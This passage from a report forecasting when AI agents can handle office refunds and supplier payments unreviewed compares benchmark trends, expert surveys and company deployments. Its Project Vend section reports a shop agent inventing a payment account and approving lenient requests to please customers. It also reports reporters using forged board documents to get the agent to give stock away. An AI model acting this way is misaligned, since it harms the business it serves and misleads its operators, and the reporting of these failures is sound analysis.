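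There is little evidence on which version is right. In the April data, most tasks had success rates between 40% and 70%, so the shape of the curve above 95% is an assumption. Mertens and colleagues warn that a different curve could materially change the dates for reaching such high rates, although the one alternative they tried gave similar results. Rater errors could also hide progress near 100%. If raters wrongly reject one good answer in 50, even a perfect model would score about 98%.

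### METR's time horizons

METR instead measures the length of tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for each task it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Programs score the work.

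*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which METR introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and GPT-5's horizon was about a third shorter than on the new one.

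In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of about three hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few long tasks that agents still fail. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, nominally 12 hours, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The 80% horizon of three hours is a better starting point because it is well inside the range that METR can measure.

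In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

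### Extending METR's trend

The hazard curves described earlier can be used to roughly estimate a 99% horizon from METR's 80% horizon. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is about 1/22 of the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of three hours implies a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. Hamilton's falling-hazard curves give a shorter 99% horizon of about one minute when *k* is 0.6, his typical value for AI models, and nearly six minutes when *k* is 0.9.

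Going from eight minutes to eight hours takes about six doublings. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, close to METR's 131 days. At that pace, an agent with a constant hazard would reach an eight-hour horizon at 99% success in spring 2028. Starting from one minute instead adds only a year. With the older seven-month doubling time, the agent would get there in late 2029 starting from eight minutes, or in mid-2031 starting from one minute.

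This calculation assumes that horizons at 99% success grow as fast as those at 50% and 80%. METR expects this because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, but nobody has measured the trend at 99%. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

The trend is a weak basis for forecasting as far ahead as 2031. By the end of that year, the 80% horizon would be about 380,000 hours, or some 190 years of full-time work, if it doubled every four months, but about 15 months of full-time work if it doubled every seven. Neither METR's tasks nor anyone else's could distinguish an agent with a 190-year horizon from one with a 50-year horizon.

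### Why the dates are so far apart

The two groups roughly agree on how fast horizons grow. In their April version, Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 3.8 months for their own tasks, about the same as METR's. The coefficients in the July version imply less than three months. Yet failure rates on their tasks take more than two years to halve.

Both can be true because success on their tasks falls only slightly as the tasks get longer. A small rise in success rates therefore greatly increases the 50% horizon, the task length at which success falls to 50%. In the April version, this horizon grew from three or four hours to a week between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, while success on tasks of three to four hours rose only from about 50% to about 65%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates directly.

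| | METR's software tasks | MIT's text-based tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the horizon to double | About 4 months | 2.7 to 3.8 months |
| Effect of one doubling on failures in short tasks | Halves them, with a constant hazard | Cuts the odds of failure by about 9% |
| Time for failures to halve | About 4 months | 1.7 to 2.8 years |

The MIT group re-estimated METR's earlier data with its own method. A tenfold increase in task length would lower a 60% success rate to about 34% on METR's tasks, but only to about 53% on the MIT tasks. METR's set includes tasks that take a person only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed the result. Errors in the MIT task lengths, which raters estimated, probably don't explain the difference either. Random errors would make success appear to fall less steeply with length, but in a simulation the typical error had to be a factor of 5.5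 to make METR's slope as flat as the MIT one.

A more plausible reason is that the work itself differs. In a long programming task, each step tends to depend on earlier ones, and a single bug can make the final test fail. A long report may just have more sections, and a weak one need not ruin the others. Scoring adds to the difference, because a program marks METR's tasks right or wrong, while a reader can accept an answer that is good enough.

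A lower starting point for office work would explain only part of the gap. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including computer use and self-driving, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. If the horizon for office work were a hundred times shorter than the one for software, four-month doubling would bring it to today's software horizon in a little over two years. The other six or more years of the gap have to come from how quickly failures decrease as the horizon lengthens.

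### Which trend suits routine office work

Office tasks are mostly short, so a firm gains little when an agent's horizon grows from three hours to thirty. The firm benefits more if agents fail less often on tasks that take a few minutes. METR's data are of little use for measuring that failure rate, because agents already succeed on nearly all of its short tasks, which leaves too few failures for a good estimate.

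Each trend can be compared with agents' current results. METR's May figure implies that the best agent should have succeeded on 99.6% of three-minute tasks if the chance of failure per minute is constant, or about 98% if it falls during the task. Yet GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its airline-service runs, and GPT-6 Astra completes 69% of the short business workflows in AutomationBench. Awkward cases in those tests account for some of the shortfall, but probably not for a failure rate more than ten times what METR's figure implies. The MIT curve gives about 85% for ten-minute tasks in late 2026, which is still higher than these test results but much closer to them.

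METR's tasks also differ from real work in that very few of them penalize mistakes, according to METR's own list of differences, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A wrong supplier payment is much harder to undo than a mistake on most of these tasks. The benchmark does show rapid improvement on one kind of work, though it doesn't measure how often an agent handles an invoice correctly. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that it reveals almost nothing.

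The MIT data are therefore the better guide to how reliable agents are at office work today, but a less certain guide to how fast that will change. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check the result. Matched invoices are easier to check this way than management memos. Agents might therefore improve faster at routine office work than at the average O*NET task, even though routine office work resembles those tasks more than it resembles programming.

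Evidence from real work inside an AI company is mixed on how fast agents are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's benchmark badly overstates what agents can do at work, and that the gap is widening. He seems right about the overstatement, because 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks in October is far below the 80% that METR found for tasks of about that length in May.

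But OpenAI's figures don't support slow progress in general. The odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, while at the MIT pace they would have grown by about a quarter. The measure Naam uses, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, grew much more slowly between June and October. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, which is repetitive, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

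Some evidence also suggests that progress has accelerated since the MIT data end. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also cautions that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

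Forecasters who assume a steady trend have underestimated progress before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, says she predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend alone implied slightly under 20. Within weeks, METR's estimate for the best model had jumped from about five hours to about 12. Cotra thinks the estimate is too noisy to take the exact figure literally, but she considers her forecasts for software much too conservative.

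### What this means for refunds and supplier payments

The table extends the MIT trend at its measured pace, twice that pace and half that pace. The thresholds are the success rates at which the accounts office can stop reviewing $60 refunds (about 93%) and $5,000 supplier payments (about 99.91%). The dates are extrapolations from the trend, not forecasts by Mertens and colleagues.

| Assumption | Success at end of 2031 | Success at end of 2036 | Reaches 93% (refunds) | Reaches 99% | Reaches 99.91% (payments) |
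|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures halve every 2.2–2.8 years | 94–96% | 98–99% | 2030–2031 | 2036–2039 | 2044–2049 |
| MIT's fitted curve, 1.5-hour tasks | 97% | 99.6% | 2029 | 2034 | 2040 |
| Failures halve twice as fast | About 99% | About 99.9% or more | 2027–2028 | 2031–2032 | 2034–2037 |
| Failures halve half as fast | 86–89% | 93–95% | 2034–2037 | 2047–2053 | After 2060 |

At the measured pace, agents become good enough for the refunds by about 2031. Doubling or halving the pace moves that date a few years earlier or later, and even at half the pace agents get there around 2036. Agents could be good enough for the supplier payments by 2036 only at double the pace, and even then they might just miss that date. METR's trend implies that agents already meet the standard for three-minute refunds and will meet the one for payments between early 2027 and late 2028. But the same calculation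 greatly overstates how well agents now do on short office tasks, so an office shouldn't plan around those dates.

The comparison with break-even rates is loose because the MIT ratings, like the expert preferences in *GDPval*, don't count costly errors. Some answers failed only because a manager would want them rewritten, while others may have passed with a wrong figure the rater overlooked. Wrong figures matter most for payments, where one error in a thousand is too many.

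The MIT averages also cover thousands of different tasks, and an office can choose which of its own tasks to give to agents. When average success reaches 95%, some kinds of task could be at 99.5% and others at 80%. Simple refunds with an order number and a clear policy may be ready for full autonomy years before the average task is, while refunds that depend on a disputed phone call may still need a clerk in 2036.

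## What experts and analysts forecast

If the MIT trend continues, agents will be reliable enough to issue $60 refunds without review by about 2031, but not to pay suppliers until the 2040s. Few forecasters directly predict when agents will work without review. Most predict what agents will be able to do or how many companies will buy them, but a company can buy a capable agent and still approve everything it does. The forecasts closest to predicting unreviewed work give dates between 2027 and about 2035.

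### When agents will do the work of employees

The earliest forecast is from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest. Fortune (2026) describes this as one of a series of similar predictions by AI leaders.

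The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports that Suleyman bases his forecast on software engineers, who he says already use AI assistance for the vast majority of their code. But these engineers still decide what to build and can reject what the AI writes. Their experience is a reason to expect capable agents soon, but a much weaker reason to expect accountants to stop checking them. Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, also sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. His forecast will probably prove wrong for unsupervised work, because less than a year remains and the best agent still fails 31% of the short workflows in AutomationBench.

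Other heads of AI companies have predicted changes in jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. He expects AI to be better than people in many areas within one or two years and the labour market to adapt later. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and Suleyman's boss, expects AI to take over some existing tasks while new and more demanding ones emerge. Neither forecast implies a particular level of autonomy for agents, since an accounts office could lose half its clerks and still have the rest approve every payment.

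Microsoft expects every organization to start becoming what it calls a frontier firm within five years, according to BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*. BCG, a consultancy, treats a company with no human employees as a later stage. Starting to reorganize around agents is a much weaker commitment than letting them act without approval.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, comes closest to a ten-year forecast. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, he objected to talk of a "year of agents" and predicted a decade of agents. He meant agents that a manager would choose over an employee or an intern. He said the agents of the time "just don't work" because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers properly and didn't remember what people told them. He expected fixing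 these problems to take about ten years, until around 2035. He called them tractable but difficult, and said a decade felt right to him after some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

Part of his case weakened within months. In February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* calls this a dramatic reversal. Agents have also become much better at using computers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeds on 87.2% of OSWorld tasks.

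His point about memory still matters for some office work. A clerk who hears that a supplier has moved will remember it the next day, but an agent can use that information only if its instructions or records include it. This is a serious handicap for an agent meant to replace an employee. It matters much less for refunds, where the written policy and the order usually contain everything the agent needs. Ten years could therefore be about right for agents that replace employees but too long for agents that handle refunds.

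The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its dates are slightly earlier than the group's previous ones. A company could reach this milestone and still keep its engineers to review the AI's code, so the milestone doesn't require full autonomy.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton doubt that agents are on course for autonomy in high-stakes work, and they suggest that unreliability may be one reason agents haven't had rapid effects on the labour market.

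### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A survey depends less on one person's intuition. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. It also surveys members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

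One question was when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The first row of the table gives the year by which the median respondent in each group saw a 50% chance of this.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
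| Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |

The experts behind these medians disagreed a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

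The experts' date of 2030 is later than METR's trend implies. In May 2026 the longest measured 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. At a doubling time of four to seven months, an agent would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. Most of the survey took place before METR published that measurement on 8 May, which may explain part of the gap. The experts may also have expected progress to slow.

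### Why 80% on long tasks is the wrong standard

An agent that meets the panel's milestone would still fail one in five eight-hour tasks. If an accounts office used it for a monthly reconciliation that takes a day, the result would be wrong in two or three months of the year. Nobody would know which months were wrong without checking, so few offices could accept the results without review.

Routine tasks are much shorter, so the agent would fail less often on them. If its chance of failure per minute were constant, it would fail about 0.14% of three-minute tasks. If that chance fell during a task at the rate Hamilton found typical for AI models, it would fail about 1%. Both figures are well below the 7% limit for refunds but above the 0.09% limit for supplier payments. An agent could therefore reach the milestone on schedule and still fail too often to pay suppliers on its own.

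Even the refund result is doubtful, because the same calculation greatly overstates how well agents now do on short office tasks. The panel's question is also about the first model to reach 80%, and that model may cost more than an office would pay to have a refund processed.

The panel's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets too high a standard for judging when agents can handle routine office work. By the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. But an agent that handles refunds needn't also outperform the best lawyers, so offices could reasonably leave refunds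 to agents long before 2050. Meeting the definition also wouldn't guarantee reliability, because a system could fall below the standard on up to a tenth of an occupation's tasks, which could include paying suppliers.

### Gartner's predictions

Gartner, a technology advisory firm, publishes some of the best-known forecasts about agents in companies. Gartner (2025) predicted that many agent projects would be canceled and that autonomous decisions would increase rapidly. In April 2026, it forecast a shift away from AI that only assists people (Gartner, 2026), and in May it forecast that many companies would withdraw autonomy from their agents (Gartner, 2026).

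| Published | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 |
| June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0% in 2024 | 2028 |
| April 2026 | Over half of enterprises stop paying for assistive AI, such as copilots | 2028 |
| May 2026 | 40% of enterprises demote or decommission autonomous agents | 2027 |

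All four forecasts concern what companies will do with agents, and none gives an error rate. A company could let an agent make 15% of its decisions even if the agent got one in ten of them wrong, or refuse to give any autonomy to an agent that was almost always right. Gartner also doesn't define a "decision". If approving a refund and setting next year's budget each count as one decision, an agent could easily make 15% of a company's decisions without making any important ones.

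Two Gartner forecasts differ on whether companies will give agents more autonomy or less. In April, Gartner expected companies to prefer systems with the authority to trigger actions themselves, starting with work that involves many approvals and tight deadlines. Staff would become "agent stewards" who supervise outcomes. This comes close to predicting full autonomy for routine office work by 2028. In May, Gartner expected two in five enterprises to shut down their agents or give them less autonomy after incidents exposed gaps in governance.

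Both forecasts could come true. A company might buy an agent that pays suppliers, find that it has paid the wrong ones, and require approval for payments again, while another agent continues to issue refunds. That company would count toward the 40%, even though most of its agents' actions still took effect without review. But the forecasts would be of very little help to an office deciding which tasks to hand over.

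Gartner gives little evidence for the numbers. The only survey in the 2025 release is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people who attended a technology webinar. Of these, 19% said their organization had made significant investments in agents, and 42% said conservative ones. The attendees aren't a random sample of businesses, and the amount their organizations have invested doesn't show how many projects they will cancel. The April and May releases don't explain how Gartner reached its figures. Gartner also sells advice on the problems it predicts. The 2025 release directs clients to a report on avoiding failure with agents, and the May release advertises conferences on agent autonomy.

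The forecasts may still prove right, since their deadlines haven't passed, but they're better treated as an analyst's opinion than as measurements. Gartner's reasons are more useful than its percentages. It expects cancellations because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, which could all persist even if agents made fewer errors. In another release from May, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027, and argued that autonomous business would eventually create more work for people.

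Gartner's 2025 advice on routine work was also more cautious than its headline numbers. It recommended agents for work that requires decisions and ordinary automation for routine workflows. If the order date and price always determine a refund, a conventional program can issue it without a language model. An agent is useful when the customer explains the problem in her own words or attaches a photograph of the damage. Some of the simplest office work may therefore run unattended without agents.

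### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts have recently underestimated progress on benchmarks. When the panel's spring survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours. The increase was more than four fifths of what the median expert had expected over eight months, and 3.1 hours already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

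The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute reports that progress on benchmarks had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

These misses are a reason to think that agents will reach the eight-hour milestone before 2030. They're weaker evidence about office work, because both involve programming. Nobody has yet compared the panel's forecasts with the number of invoices that agents process correctly without review.

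### Self-driving cars

By contrast, forecasts about self-driving cars were too optimistic. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and in September 2012 its cofounder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Karpathy recalls a practically perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in an early car from the project, which later became Waymo. He thought then that driverless cars were very close.

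Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. This took eight years, rather than the five Brin had forecast. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 brought the service to 14 cities. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. Still, 14 years after Brin's forecast, most Americans can't order a driverless car where they live.

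If forecasts about agents slipped in the same proportion, a five-year forecast for 2031 would come true in 2034 for the first users, and a ten-year forecast for 2036 would come true in 2042. But one example isn't enough to justify adjusting forecasts in general, especially since people remember self-driving cars partly because they were late.

The reason for the delay matters more than its length, because a perfect test ride reveals little about how often a car fails. A car that fails on one ride in ten will still complete nine out of ten demonstrations. At one failure per 10,000 rides, Waymo would have had about 150 failures in California in September. A failure on the road can also kill someone, so a driverless car has to be far more reliable than an agent that issues $60 refunds. Paying suppliers is more like driving, because both need error rates so low that a good demonstration proves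 almost nothing.

Waymo has dealt with this by limiting where its cars drive and adding new areas gradually. It was still expanding this way in October 2026, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). It also keeps remote staff who advise cars that get stuck. An office can do much the same by giving an agent one type of refund at a time and keeping a clerk available for unusual cases. This makes some autonomy possible much earlier than a forecast date for automating the whole job would suggest.

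Removing the driver also doesn't guarantee a cheap service. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drive carry no passenger. Taxis with human drivers sometimes travel empty too, but fares still have to cover those miles. Failed attempts by AI agents similarly cost money, even when they do no harm.

Offices should be able to introduce agents faster than Waymo introduces cars, because software needs no new vehicles or city maps. But Waymo can gather evidence of reliability faster, because its California cars complete 3,500 rides in less than two hours. An office that makes 100 supplier payments a week would need 35 weeks to make the roughly 3,500 error-free payments that would show an agent is reliable enough to pay suppliers alone. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so the agent might be out of date before the trial ended. The office would then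 have to repeat the trial with the new model or keep using the old one.

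## What companies' use of agents shows

Companies already let agents act without approval, mainly in programming, where most mistakes are easy to undo. Elsewhere, developers usually have people check what an agent produces, or they limit what it can change. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, comes closest to leaving a routine office task to AI on a large scale. Its AI assistant handles most customer-service chats, but Klarna doesn't publish how many go wrong.

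### How much autonomy agents have now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a search or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its Claude models. The other covers Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The researchers couldn't read the records because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify them.

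| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | |
| Median time the agent works before it stops | About 45 seconds |
| Working time that one run in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Runs that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced users |
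| **Customers' agents** | |
| Tool calls by agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| Tool calls with a person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

A programmer who automatically approves every action comes close to giving the agent full autonomy, but she can still watch it and stop it. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than less experienced users do, and they also interrupt more runs. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the records can't show whether anyone was watching the 91% of runs that nobody interrupted.

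The doubling of automatic approval doesn't prove that people learn to trust the agent. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run without approving each action.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Claude Code's longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that something other than capability limited them. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a longer run isn't necessarily more accurate, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. Its conclusion also applies mostly to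 programming, where a mistake is easier to undo than a wrong payment.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of all actions, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher. If an agent took 20 steps to pay each invoice and only the last step, sending the money, could not be undone, 5% of its actions would be irreversible, but every task would include one. If tasks averaged 20 tool calls, 0.8% of calls could mean that as many as 16% of tasks included something irreversible. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly.

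People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. So companies haven't started by removing people from simple work. Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Some agents already do simple clerical work with little direction. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated agents that send meeting reminders 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and agents that retrieve patients' medical records 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These ratings cover only what Anthropic can see, and customers may review an agent's work later in their own systems.

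Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A later Anthropic study extends the Claude Code data to April 2026 and covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. It is also mainly about coding.

### What the developers of agents report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) cover a much wider range of work. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the interviews and the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields.

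Of the 60 developers who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most about ten, and 47% said fewer than five. This alone doesn't rule out full autonomy, because an agent that issues a refund in eight steps would finish before reaching a ten-step limit. An accounts office needs to know whether a person intervenes before the money is sent.

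Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and their agents worked only within it. Agents usually suggested actions, and human experts gave final approval. Some teams let their agents read data but not change it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

Of the 31 developers who answered a survey question about how they evaluate their agents, 74% named checks by people, 52% checks by another language model and 42% fixed rules. The 74% represents only 23 systems, so it could easily be off by 15 percentage points. It also includes checks during development, so it isn't the share of agents that need approval for each action.

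One interviewed team uses an agent to help clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, which is close to routine office work. A second model scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others, and the rest go through without review. But the team often learns about mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. Even with the sampling, it would struggle to calculate an error rate quickly.

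Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The version they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 still uses the 2025 data. Models have improved a great deal since then, so developers may have loosened their limits on agents. The reasons for those limits may change more slowly. Teams told the researchers that a newer model can break a system tuned to an older one, and some keep the old model running for that reason.

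### What executives report

In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

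Few companies have scaled their use of agents in any given department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that even in IT, where agents are most common, only 12% of respondents report scaling them.

The effect on profits hasn't grown with the use of AI. As in 2025, about 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit, and 6% reported both a contribution of at least 5% and "significant" value. By contrast, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Job cuts were also less common than expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents at companies using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents said it had.

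A survey of this kind can show only whether managers think they are using agents widely and what they believe the agents have achieved. Of those who answered the question about their own work, 44% held top executive posts, and a chief executive may not know whether clerks still approve every refund. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, didn't audit the profit figures. A company that is scaling agents may still require them to get permission before acting.

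The rise from 27% to 40% is fair evidence that large companies are adopting agents, but almost no evidence that they are letting agents work alone. The flat profit figure is also ambiguous. Savings may be small because staff still check everything, or because the agents are new or expensive to run. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their company's use of AI.

### Klarna's customer service

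Klarna has published more about its use of AI in customer service than most companies, and its account has changed several times. In 2024 it said its assistant did work equivalent to 700 customer-service jobs. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do all the jobs people do. Fortune (2025) reports that three months later he said focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that the company would invest in human support.

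The rehiring began with a two-person pilot, according to Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, which relays an interview with Bloomberg, though many headlines treated it as a retreat. Within days, Siemiatkowski insisted that Klarna was giving AI more work. In *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he says the assistant handles about 1.3 million errands a month, which would previously have taken about 800 people. Klarna told Kantrowitz that the assistant covered two thirds of customer-service chats, with the same average satisfaction score as human staff and 25% fewer repeat inquiries. It resolved a chat in two minutes on average, compared with eleven for human staff.

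Nobody approves the assistant's answers in these chats before customers see them, so this is full autonomy at scale. The comparison with human staff is harder to trust because the assistant quickly answers simple questions, such as whether a payment has gone through, while people take many of the complicated cases. Customers with simple questions are probably easier to satisfy and less likely to come back. Satisfaction scores could therefore be equal even if the assistant handles the same kinds of questions worse than people do, and the nine minutes saved must come partly from its easier questions.

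Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. A customer may be happy with a refund she shouldn't have received, or with a clear explanation that is wrong. If 1% of the errands went wrong, Klarna would have 13,000 errors a month, and many might never lead to complaints.

Klarna (2026) says that since late 2022 its revenue has grown by 104%, its operating expenses have fallen by 8% and its headcount has fallen by 49%, and it credits AI for these changes. But the figures cover the whole business, so they don't show how much AI contributed. Klarna also stopped replacing most employees who left, and it outsourced some of its customer service, so changes in customer service work may not appear in its headcount.

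Klarna lets AI answer its own customers without review, but it is more cautious with its newest product, a personal assistant for shopping, returns and bookings that it announced in November 2026. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, the assistant drafts replies to the customer's emails but leaves the customer to approve them.

### Anthropic's shop

In Project Vend, an agent had more freedom, and its customers tried to take advantage of it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work.

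Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a shop run by an AI agent lost money. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and gave employees a 25% discount although nearly all of its customers were employees. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Avoiding these mistakes did not require advanced reasoning. A program that refused any sale below cost would have prevented the worst of them.

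In the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic used newer models and added shops in New York and London. It gave the agent better records, including what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to these procedures, which are similar to those an accounts office already has.

Anthropic also added a second agent to act as the shop's chief executive, but this helped less. The number of discounts fell, but the supervising agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and had the same tendency to please. Employees also nearly persuaded the shopkeeper to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price, a type of contract that has been illegal in the United States since 1958.

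Outsiders did more damage when The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the system in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock and used forged board documents to overrule its supervisor, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars. The reporters were trying to break the system, so this isn't an estimate of normal losses. But some customers will also lie to get refunds, and a test with cooperative customers would miss that risk. Performance did improve between the two phases, because of the shop's design as well as better models.

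### Meta's phone calls

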